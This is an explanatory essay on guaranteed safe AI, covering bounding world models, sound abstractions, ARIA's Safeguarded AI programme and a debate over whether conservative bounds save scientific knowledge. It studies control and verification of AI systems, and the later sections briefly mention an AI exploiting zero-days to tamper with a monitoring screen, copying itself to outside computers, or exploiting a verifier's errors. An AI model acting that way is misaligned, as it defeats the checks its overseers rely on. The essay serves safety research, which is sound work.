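# World models that bound outcomes instead of predicting them: does conservatism reduce the scientific judgment required?

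## What it means for a world model to bound outcomes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving, before an AI system acts, that its actions will keep the risk of harm within an agreed limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains, and that very powerful or highly autonomous AI systems should meet the kind of standard that regulators already apply to aircraft and nuclear plants.

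The proposals share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that proves or checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. One of the paper's examples is making DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin, and the system must verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

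Everything the verifier proves depends on the world model, and a model of disease, traffic or an economy is hard to get right. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the model should therefore cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and these effects should be, "if feasible", "conservatively overapproximated". An over-approximation is a model whose set of allowed behaviours includes every real behaviour, and usually others. Its advocates hope that it will be easier to build than a predictive model because it need not identify which behaviour will occur. But choosing the bounds may require the same scientific judgment that prediction would have needed.

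Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a publicly funded programme based on this idea, with £59m in backing according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. In the founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted teams of people to audit the mathematical models before anyone took them as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might occur. The second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann wrote in May 2026, makes cybersecurity the first application and drops the earlier plan to fine-tune frontier AI models. It keeps the aim of extending formal proof from deterministic models to probabilistic ones, and then to models that use sets of probabilities.

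### Predictions, probabilities and sets

In machine learning, a "world model" is usually a model that predicts what will happen. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes a learned model that takes an estimate of the current state and a possible action and returns a probability distribution over what comes next. A planner runs the model forward under several candidate actions and picks the action with the best predicted outcome.

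A bounding model gives a range meant to contain every possible outcome, without assigning probabilities within it. Suppose a car brakes from a fixed speed. A model that predicts a single outcome might give a stopping distance of 40 metres. A probabilistic model might give an average of 40 metres, with 95 per cent of stops between 34 and 46. A bounding model might give only a range of 30 to 55 metres. A single stop of 56 metres would refute the bounding model. A probabilistic model would usually give that stop some small probability, so it would take a run of stops to show that its numbers were wrong.

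Engineers who verify physical machines already work this way. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues built models of a car's brake system that return, for each moment, the set of all outputs the brakes could produce, called the reachable set (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). If the reachable set never touches the unsafe region, no behaviour in the model is unsafe, and proving this doesn't require identifying which behaviours are likely.

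The members of the set can also be probability distributions, and the formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix allows for this. Write *S* for the possible states of the world, *A* for the system's possible actions and *O* for the observations it may receive. A world model is then a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)).

Here Δ(*O* × *S*) stands for all probability distributions over the next observation and state, and 𝒫 for sets of such distributions. The model returns a set of candidate distributions for each state and action. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case where each set has one member. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result falls in a permitted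 range.

### The vocabulary of bounds

A bound is sound if the true value never falls outside it. If the slowest run on a bus route takes 34 minutes, "under an hour" is sound and "under 30 minutes" is not. A bound is tight if it is close to the true extreme, like 35 minutes here, and loose if it is far away, like three hours. A vacuous bound, such as "the probability that the bus is late is between 0 and 1", is sound only because it rules nothing out.

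It is easy to make a bound sound by widening it far enough, or tight by guessing a narrow range, but hard to do both at once. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) require sets that are large enough to cover every behaviour of the real system and otherwise as small as possible.

Another term for what a bounding model leaves open is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. It is uncertainty to which one assigns no single probability, such as how often a newly invented valve will jam when the valve has no record. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that declining to give a number can come from a clear judgment that any number would be arbitrary on the available evidence.

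A nondeterministic model lists several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must cover all of them. A model of a pedestrian at the kerb might list "waits" and "steps out", and a driving system would then have to be safe in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in general this way, since a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate may not be achievable. Each listed behaviour may itself involve chance.

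Dalrymple argues in the programme thesis that a modeller cannot always spread probability evenly over the possibilities, because some spaces of possibilities have no natural measure to define "evenly". Even where measures exist, they can conflict. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 metres. Spreading probability evenly over the side length gives a one-half chance that the side is below 1.5 metres. Spreading it evenly over the volume, which is between 1 and 8 cubic metres, gives a chance of about one third. A modeller who states only the range does not have to choose between these probabilities.

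A credal set falls between a bare list and a single distribution. It is a set of probability distributions, any of which may be the right one. The set is usually convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0, if all sixty are yellow, to 2/3, if all sixty are blue. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest, so blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The theory of reasoning with such sets is called imprecise probability.

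For safety, the upper probability of harm is usually the number that matters. Suppose drawing blue is the harmful event and the specification allows it a probability of at most 0.1. The draw fails because the upper probability of blue, 2/3, is larger than 0.1, even though the urn may contain no blue marbles. Someone who counted the marbles might have been able to allow the draw.

### Sound in the model, sound in the world

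The word "sound" has two meanings here, and a real guarantee requires both. A calculation is sound relative to its model when its conclusion holds in every case the model allows, which is a mathematical property that a computer can check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and at level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. But the verifier in their formal definition uses only the policy and the world model, so its proof applies only to that policy in that model.

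A model is sound relative to the world when everything that can really happen is among the behaviours it allows. Control engineers state the condition as an inclusion between sets. If 𝒴ₖ(*M*) is the set of outputs the model can reach at step *k*, and 𝒴ₖ(*T*) is the set the real system can reach, then

𝒴ₖ(*M*) ⊇ 𝒴ₖ(*T*)

must hold at every step, for every admissible starting state and sequence of inputs. If the model's set then stays clear of the unsafe region, so does the real set inside it. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this inclusion is both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from model to system. The same work names the difficulty, which is that nobody has the set 𝒴ₖ(*T*) for a physical system. Measurements have to stand in for it, and measurements record what the system has done so far, while the condition concerns everything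 it could do.

What the model has to contain also depends on the specification. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give the example of a pendulum at rest that receives one small disturbance, either *a* or −*a*. At each of the next two readings the angle can be *a* or −*a*, but the two readings always agree. A model that contains every angle the real pendulum can have at each reading is enough to prove a limit on the angle, but not a claim about the order of events, because it can still leave out a real sequence of angles. Claims about sequences need a model that contains every trajectory the real system can follow, which is a stricter condition.

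Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ways to narrow the gap between model and world. The more ambitious is to prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that every transition those laws permit has a counterpart in the simpler model. They think current physics is reliable enough for this in the domains that matter. But they concede that physics alone will not be enough to determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

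A more modest way is to allow explicitly for error. If there is reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over *n* steps in the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. The verifier cannot prove ε from the model, because ε describes how well the model fits the world.

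### A vessel that must not overheat

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a vessel starts at 40 degrees and must stay at or below 50. Cooling removes 2 degrees an hour, and a heat source adds a varying amount.

If the modeller predicts a steady input of 2 degrees an hour, heating and cooling cancel and the predicted temperature stays at 40 degrees. A probabilistic model might instead draw a new input each hour, with every value between 1 and 3 degrees equally likely. The chance that the vessel is above 50 degrees at the thirtieth hour is then less than one in a thousand. This probability depends on the hourly inputs being independent, so that high and low inputs tend to cancel, and a valve that sticks open would break that assumption.

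A bounding model keeps the range from 1 to 3 and makes no assumption about how the input moves within it. In the worst case the input stays at 3 and the vessel warms by 3 − 2 = 1 degree an hour, so after *t* hours the temperature is at most 40 + *t*. The model therefore guarantees safety for 10 hours, even if the valve sticks. It can't determine whether the vessel is too hot after 12 hours, because a steady input of 3 would have brought it to 52 degrees and a steady input of 1 would have cooled it to 28. Without more information about the input, the lower probability that the vessel is too hot at that point is 0 and the upper probability is 1, so the bounds are vacuous.

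Suppose a more cautious modeller assumes a range from 0 to 6. The worst case is then warming of 4 degrees an hour, so the guarantee shrinks to 10/4 = 2.5 hours. An operator who could have left the vessel alone for a working day must now return within that time.

If the real input can reach 4, the vessel can warm by 2 degrees an hour and reach its limit after 5 hours. The table compares the two assumed ranges with one whose upper end is correct.

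| Assumed heat input (degrees an hour) | Fastest warming (degrees an hour) | Guaranteed safe time | Highest temperature after 10 hours | Status if the real input can reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 10 hours | 50 degrees | False: the vessel can pass 50 after 5 hours |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 5 hours | 60 degrees | True and tight |
| 0 to 6 | 4 | 2.5 hours | 80 degrees | True but loose |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and a verifier would accept all three proofs. Although the 10-hour guarantee follows from its model, it is false for the vessel, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the fault.

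The lower end of the range does not affect the result, because only the largest input determines how soon the upper limit could be reached. For any largest input *h* above 2, the guaranteed time is 10/(*h* − 2) hours, so lowering *h* from 3 to 2.5 would double the guarantee to 20 hours. The modeller does not need to know the average input, the distribution of inputs or how one hour's input depends on the last. The modeller does need to justify a largest input of 3 rather than 6, perhaps from the heater's rated power, a year of temperature logs or the chemistry of what is in the vessel.

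## The case that a true bound is enough

The modeller of the vessel had to justify only one number, the largest heat input, and could leave the rest of the heater's behaviour unexplained. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI think modellers can treat much of the world the same way.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made an early version of the case in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The post divides an AI system's work into learning a world model from scientific data, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Before any plan takes effect, an algorithm has to prove bounds on how the plan performs in the world model, and people have to understand the model as well as they understand existing science.

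The world model in this design is a credal set, which one commenter on the post summed up as a convex set "that hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". In the commenter's example, an AI system must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without having any other large effect. A proof would have to show that the system's plan works with fairly high probability in every model in the set.

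The same commenter saw that most of the difficulty lies in choosing the set of models. It must be wide enough that any harmful plan looks harmful in at least one model, and narrow enough that some useful plan passes in all of them. If the set included every movement of heat that physics permits, however unlikely, no plan would pass. The commenter thought that if the idea was right, a small worked example should exist, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

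In 2022 Dalrymple still wanted a fairly accurate model. One hypothesis in the post was that people could train a model that describes the critical dynamics "accurately enough" to end the most dangerous period of AI development. Two years later, Dalrymple and colleagues included over-approximation in the definition of guaranteed safe AI and added that a world model need not be complete or precise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went further, arguing that the crux is whether the model is sound, not whether it is "maximally precise".

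### What a bound lets the modeller leave out

A weaker claim is easier to get right. Suppose a modeller predicts that a vessel will be at 43 degrees and it reaches 45. The prediction was wrong, but the claim that the vessel would stay below 50 was right. Ammann uses a similar example and borrows a distinction from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. A model can be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, without being complete, meaning that it implies everything that is true. A safety guarantee needs soundness, while completeness only makes it more informative.

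An exact prediction of a quantity implies a bound on it, so a modeller never needs more knowledge to bound the quantity than to predict it exactly. Bounding can take less knowledge because a bound doesn't have to determine the exact value. How much less depends on how tight the bound has to be, so logic alone cannot determine it.

The modeller can also leave out whole variables. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for only as much detail as the safety specification and the setting require. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires that the new program do what the old one did and lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of limits on the inputs and a threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do. It does not predict which inputs will arrive or whether anyone will attack. Researchers disagree about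 how much easier this makes it to bound software vulnerabilities.

Restricting the model to what is relevant saves much less work in other examples from the same paper. An AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate needs a model of how the climate responds to each intervention. One that diagnoses disease needs a model of the human body and of the environmental causes of illness. The restriction saves a lot of work when harm can arise in only a few ways, but very little when almost everything in the system can contribute to it.

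People are often the hardest part of a world model, but a nondeterministic model can list what they might do without predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence, and they would also use nondeterminism for other very complex systems. The verifier then has to prove safety for every combination of the listed behaviours, so three pedestrians who may each wait or step out give eight cases.

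A list of possible behaviours also stays true when their frequencies change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's record of a million safe test miles may stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A world model that gave aggressive driving a fixed probability would have the same weakness, but one that only lists it as possible stays true however common it becomes, as long as drivers do nothing missing from the list. This matters more for powerful AI systems, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect to create unprecedented situations themselves.

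Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, objected that a guarantee about the world would need detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. Ammann replied that this is true of a deterministic model, which turns one exact starting state into one exact future, but that a bounding model can start from a range. Suppose a poor thermometer shows only that the vessel starts between 38 and 43 degrees. If the heat input never exceeds 3 degrees an hour, the vessel warms by at most 1 degree an hour and cannot pass 50 for 7 hours. That is 3 hours shorter than the 10-hour guarantee when the start was known to be 40 degrees. The guarantee would shrink far more in a chaotic system, where small differences at the start grow quickly.

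Ammann adds that a modeller can often skip microscopic detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, which Ammann considers good enough to beat most people. But the springs predict the bounce without bounding it, and Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore better evidence for simple models than for sound ones.

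Some critics think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a system that plans to do harm needs to understand only one route that works, while a sound model has to cover every route. They also answer, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

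### Why a proof about the model can hold for the real system

Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for a sound abstraction in a footnote. Let *X* be the set of states of the real system, with the AI system's policy fixed. The true dynamics are a function *f* : *X* → Δ*X*, which gives, for each state, the probability distribution over the next state. Let *Y* be a simpler set of abstract states with its own dynamics, *g* : *Y* → Δ*Y*. An abstraction relation *a* : *X* → 𝒫*Y* links each real state to the abstract states that describe it. The abstract model is sound when

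*f* ∘ *a* ≼ *a* ∘ *g*.

Each composition is read from left to right. On the left side, the real system takes a step and the modeller then describes the state it reaches. On the right side, the modeller describes the starting state and the model then takes a step. Because a real state may have several descriptions, each side yields a set of probability distributions over abstract states. Every distribution in the left set must also be in the right set, so the model allows at least everything the real system can do, as seen through the modeller's descriptions.

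The condition concerns a single step, but it extends to longer periods by repetition. Applying it twice gives

*f* ∘ *f* ∘ *a* ≼ *f* ∘ *a* ∘ *g* ≼ *a* ∘ *g* ∘ *g*,

and the same substitution works for any number of steps. Now suppose a verifier proves that, from every description of the starting state, the model is in an unsafe abstract state after *n* steps with probability at most *p*. Suppose also that every unsafe real state has at least one unsafe description. Then the real system is unsafe after *n* steps with probability at most *p*. The real distribution is one of those that the proof has already covered.

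The condition includes the true dynamics *f*, so establishing it requires some knowledge of the real system, but the modeller doesn't have to know *f* exactly. If the heat input stays between 1 and 3 degrees an hour, the vessel's temperature changes by at most 1 degree an hour in either direction. Suppose the abstract states are bands one degree wide. From the band 43 to 44, the model allows three bands for the next hour: 42 to 43, 43 to 44, and 44 to 45. (Here *g* returns a set of possibilities, as the paper's formal definition of a world model permits.) The condition then holds for every *f* that respects the limit of 1 degree an hour, whether the heater runs steadily, at random or with a stuck valve.

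The simpler description makes the guarantee a little shorter. A vessel at 40 degrees starts in the band 40 to 41, and after 9 hours the highest band it can reach is 49 to 50. After 10 hours the model also includes the band 50 to 51, so the proof covers only 9 hours, while a calculation with exact temperatures gave 10. The guarantee is still true, because the model's only errors are to include temperatures the vessel can't reach.

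### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Their scale covers much more than bounding models. In the table, a probabilistic causal model describes what causes what, and with what probability.

| Level | World model | Where bounding enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nowhere |
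| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Nowhere: the simulator predicts |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models that scientists have written | Optional |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by human experts | Optional: the experts can audit ranges as well as probabilities |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Required by the definition of the level |
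| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | Complete: the proof excludes no possibility |

Bounding is required only at the top of the scale. A model at level 2 or 3 may rely on probabilities someone has estimated. In the programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple aimed the machine-learning work at levels 2 to 4.

Level 4 takes the true dynamics from physics. Current theories leave out effects such as quantum gravity, so the safety specification would also have to forbid moving the system into domains where those theories fail. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the immense computation required. They suggest building large models out of smaller approximate ones, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

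A proof at level 5 holds in every possible world, so it needs no judgment about which one we live in. But few useful claims about harm are true in every possible world. The paper suggests this level for a system's sensors and rules it out for social phenomena. A single system can mix levels, using strict models of its own machinery and weaker models of the people around it.

### When the bound is too loose

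If the modellers are so cautious that their bound is too loose, the verifier cannot show that the policy meets the specification, and nobody deploys it. Dalrymple has described this as a flop rather than a "foom", slang for sudden, runaway growth in an AI system's power. In the 2022 post, Dalrymple makes the same argument about the whole plan. If one of its main hypotheses were false, Dalrymple expected people to find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

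The argument is right about loose bounds. The vessel's operator could see at once that a 2.5-hour guarantee was too short for a 10-hour absence, but could not see that the 10-hour guarantee was false. The number the verifier computes reveals when a bound is too loose to be useful, but not when an assumption is false, although advocates would also monitor the running system for observations that contradict the model. The argument therefore gives modellers a good reason to choose wide bounds when in doubt, but it doesn't protect them from a bound they wrongly believe is wide enough.

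Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so a guaranteed safe system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

A backup controller also makes loose bounds more useful. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a more conservative one stands ready to take over. The verifier has to prove only that, over the next few steps, the system will stay in a state from which the conservative controller can recover. It does not have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

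For the vessel, this could be a device that checks the temperature every hour and cuts off the heat if it is above 46 degrees. Under the cautious assumption of 0 to 6, the vessel warms by at most 4 degrees between checks, so if it is at 46 or below at one check, it cannot be above 50 at the next. If it is above 46, it starts to cool once the heat is off. The same bound that protected an unattended vessel for 2.5 hours now protects it for as long as the device works. But the device will sometimes cut the heat when there is no danger.

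This is probably the advocates' best answer to the complaint that sound bounds will be too loose, because a bound only has to be tight over the time it takes to intervene. But it depends on having a quick and reliable way to intervene, like the vessel's cut-off, and a company that has already shipped a dangerous DNA sequence doesn't have one.

### What ARIA funded

ARIA's programme turned these arguments into a research plan. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple called for a modelling language that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", an algebraic structure used here to fix how uncertain steps combine into longer sequences. Dynamics in this language would include any rule for deducing something about one part of a system's behaviour from information about another, so a rule that gives only an upper limit on a temperature would qualify, as would a full equation for it. According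 to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams' ultimate goal is to "formally model and soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications.

The 2024 thesis also included a test of usefulness. A machine-learning team would use simulation to train a controller for a complex and important system, with provable bounds on the probability of harm. The controller would have to outperform uncertified ones in both ordinary performance and resilience to adverse events. A model with loose bounds would have failed this test. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple relaxed the standard of proof to allow estimates that are sure to become correct only as computing time grows without limit, provided the method also searches for worst cases.

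Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favoured problems that scientists already understood. They excluded areas that lack a solid scientific consensus, are difficult to measure, or are "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". The ideal problem, such as balancing an electricity grid, was hard only because it had many parts. Such problems are sensible choices for a first demonstration, but success on them would be weak evidence that bounding helps where scientists cannot predict outcomes, which is where its advocates most need it to help.

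The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applications area. According to the programme's web page, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. The modellers drew on a lot of expert knowledge, even though the field was made by people and runs on written procedures.

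The programme changed direction in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations. Many of the capabilities the machine-learning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA stopped selecting that team, which was to receive £18m, and decided to expand the modelling and proof tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall protecting connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

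ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which made cybersecurity more urgent. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps a single framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty but starts with software. This choice has a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort required for formal verification has historically grown steeply with system size, and Ammann expects AI to reduce it.

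Physical control systems and scientific models are still planned for later. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for "consistency" instead of "correctness". That would be much weaker than the original claim, since a consistent model can still leave out what actually happens.

By late 2026 ARIA had committed £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On the programme's funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system so that ARIA can find false assumptions that the proofs cannot reveal.

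ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of bounding. But the cancelled work included the planned comparison between certified and uncertified controllers. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its current projects will test whether bounds are true and useful for software well before they do so for a power grid or an epidemic.

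## The objection that a useful bound needs nearly as much knowledge as a prediction

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger also used a software example to question how much knowledge a conservative world model requires. He tested Dalrymple's plan against a very modest guarantee. A user wants a screen that always shows which Python program is running on a computer, and an AI system that uses the same computer must not tamper with the screen. The system could tamper with it by exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.

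Roger asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day on the machine, or whether engineers would have to verify all the software and hardware. Dalrymple believed the whole modelling project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Roger thought this could not be right if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones. He also raised the cheaper possibility of a crude model that returns "maybe a zero-day" for any action outside the few it describes.

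Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this example to make a general objection in a 2024 online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Greenblatt argued that conservatism "doesn't seem to buy much", because most of the difficulty lies in building a model that predicts the world well. Even a very conservative model has to distinguish zero-days from safe code, or nobody could run any code. Greenblatt thought that making that distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

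### What the model has to distinguish

The objection can be put as a condition on the bounds. Let *U*(*a*) be the upper probability of harm from an action *a*, and let τ be the highest probability of harm that the safety specification allows. The verifier permits an action only if its upper probability is at most τ. To permit a good action *g* and forbid a bad action *b*, the two bounds must fall on opposite sides of the limit:

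*U*(*g*) ≤ τ < *U*(*b*).

A bad action *b* has, by definition, a true probability of harm above τ. If the bounds are sound relative to the world, *U*(*b*) is never below that probability, so it is automatically above τ as well. The hard part of meeting the condition is bringing *U*(*g*) down to τ.

The verifier cannot permit *g* and forbid *b* if the model describes the two actions in the same way. If the model contains nothing about vulnerabilities and classes both actions as "running a program", both have the same upper bound. That bound must be above τ to be true of *b*, so the verifier forbids *g* as well. Making the model more conservative only raises the bound.

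Suppose an AI system offers two software updates, and the limit on the probability of serious harm is 1 per cent. The true probability is 0.2 per cent for update A and 20 per cent for update B, which hides an exploit. The table shows what happens under four world models.

| World model | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes the updates | 0.5% | 40% | Permits A, forbids B |
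| The same, with one percentage point added to each bound | 1.5% | 41% | Forbids both |
| Treats the updates alike, with a sound bound | 40% | 40% | Forbids both |
| Treats the updates alike, with the bound lowered to let A through | 1% | 1% | Permits both, and the bound for B is false |

The verifier already forbade B, so the extra percentage point in the second row added no safety, but it deprived the user of update A. Widening every bound can therefore remove every permitted action without making anyone safer.

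So far the example supports Greenblatt, but the condition still requires less knowledge than prediction does. The modeller doesn't need to know that A's probability of harm is 0.2 per cent, since any bound between that and 1 per cent would let A through. Nor does anyone have to recognise the exploit in B, because the verifier blocks any action it cannot clear. A predictive model would need an accurate probability for each update, while a bounding model only has to clear enough useful actions and no harmful ones. How much knowledge this saves depends on how many harmless actions the user can do without.

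### Clearing one action at a time

Roger had pictured a guarantee about the state of the computer, which would require showing that its software contained no zero-days. A defender of the plan replied that the guarantee could apply to each action instead. To let an AI system add a column to a spreadsheet, for example, the verifier would only have to show that doing so is extremely unlikely to exploit a zero-day, even if the machine has many. Roger agreed that good bounds seemed easier to get this way.

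Another reply pointed out that programmers already have conservative tools for checking code. One method, abstract interpretation, replaces the exact values in a program with ranges that include them. Suppose a program writes to a list with ten places, numbered 0 to 9. If the analysis shows that the position is always between 0 and 7, the program cannot make the error of writing outside the list, which attackers often exploit. If the range comes out as 0 to 12, the tool raises an alarm, even if the position never passes 9. The tool doesn't need a catalogue of attacks, but it rejects some safe programs.

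The defender who proposed judging actions also suggested using rejections in training. Whenever the world model cannot rule out that an action exploits a zero-day, the trainers would reject the action and penalise the AI system. The system should then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify, so the world model would not have to keep up with everything the system could do. But a system that does nothing is the easiest to verify, so the trainers must also reward useful work. The defender accepted that nobody knows how much useful work they could ask for before this conflicts with keeping actions easy to verify.

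Roger remained doubtful that a formal process could soon certify real interactions with a codebase as safe while rejecting few enough safe ones to be competitive. Computers were also the easy case, and Roger did not know how anyone would begin to prove that a sentence will not persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand.

AI systems have since learned to write machine-checked proofs, so Roger's guess about software is less secure than it was in 2023. But they have also increased the amount of code to check. According to the web page of the programme Dalrymple founded, AI agents write software much faster than human engineers, and verification has not kept up.

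Judging actions separately requires a strict limit on each one if there are many. Dalrymple (writing as davidad) discussed an overall limit of one catastrophe per thousand years with Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. An AI system that takes 1,000 consequential actions a day takes 365 million in that time. Adding up the risks would guarantee the overall limit only if the upper bounds on each action's risk averaged less than about three in a billion. Scientists can rarely support such a low bound with data, though engineers can sometimes support it by design, for instance by giving the AI system no connection to the part of the machine that controls the screen.

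### Partial knowledge and existing tools

Greenblatt asked how anyone who was conservative over a million models could do anything. Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, replied that people can be almost sure of part of a description while knowing very little about the whole. If someone picks a building on Earth at random, the probability of any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. A million models of the building would have different floor plans but would all include a door, so a guarantee that depended only on the door would hold in all of them.

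Skalse also suggested that one can be confident the stock market will grow on average without knowing its path. Such confidence is less helpful for safety, because the harmful event is often a rare departure from the average. A pension fund that must never lose half its value needs a bound on the worst fall, and the average growth rate doesn't provide one.

Greenblatt also argued that restricting the model to variables that matter for safety would save little, because almost anything in the world can affect them. Similarly, a text predictor that only had to predict scientific papers in lower case would still need to understand the science.

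Skalse answered that this depends on the specification, and gave examples from existing practice:

- Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who will use it.
- Programmers can prove that a program will finish within a certain time and amount of memory without predicting its inputs.
- Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate.

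Skalse thought a fairly simple model might also be enough to prove that an AI system will never copy itself to an outside computer, communicate outside a trusted channel or tamper with a particular sensor.

Greenblatt accepted that checks like these improve safety, but replied that people can already do them with conventional tools. Greenblatt's test for a new world model was whether it would let anyone verify something important that they can't verify now. Greenblatt could not imagine a model that did this without being highly intelligent, and thought that even a perfectly readable model with the abilities of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would be of no use for it.

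The rejoinder is a fair criticism of the examples, but anyone who makes it also accepts that bounding works. Engineers prove useful things about bridges without predicting earthquakes. The remaining dispute is over how far the method extends beyond problems that engineers already know how to isolate.

Skalse's main example of a new area where verification might work was a detailed computer model of the human body. Such a model might make it possible to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and so to check drugs proposed by an AI system, even if that system contained much knowledge that the model lacked. Skalse thought AI tools could plausibly help build the model fairly soon. Skalse agreed that a readable GPT-3 would not help to prove safety, because its abilities are "wide but shallow" and verification requires abilities that are "narrow but deep".

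This example shows that a world model can be much narrower than the AI system it constrains. But a model detailed enough to clear new drugs would be a major achievement in predictive biology, so the example doesn't show that bounding is easier than predicting. A cruder model could clear sugar and salt at ordinary doses, but that wouldn't help anyone find new drugs.

### Knowing the rules without knowing how to play

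In another comment, Skalse used a chess example that makes a stronger argument against Greenblatt's comparison with the AI's own intelligence. In the example, developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program within a certain number of moves. They could hire people to play against it, find the games it loses and train it on those, but the testers might miss a winning strategy. They could instead train a second network to model the rules of chess and then prove that, under those rules, no opponent can win within the limit.

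The rules are much easier to learn than good play. The developers could estimate how often the second network gets the rules wrong, and could stop the chess program if a real game contradicted the network's predictions. Skalse acknowledged that the guarantee would still not be absolute, partly because the chess program might exploit the network's errors.

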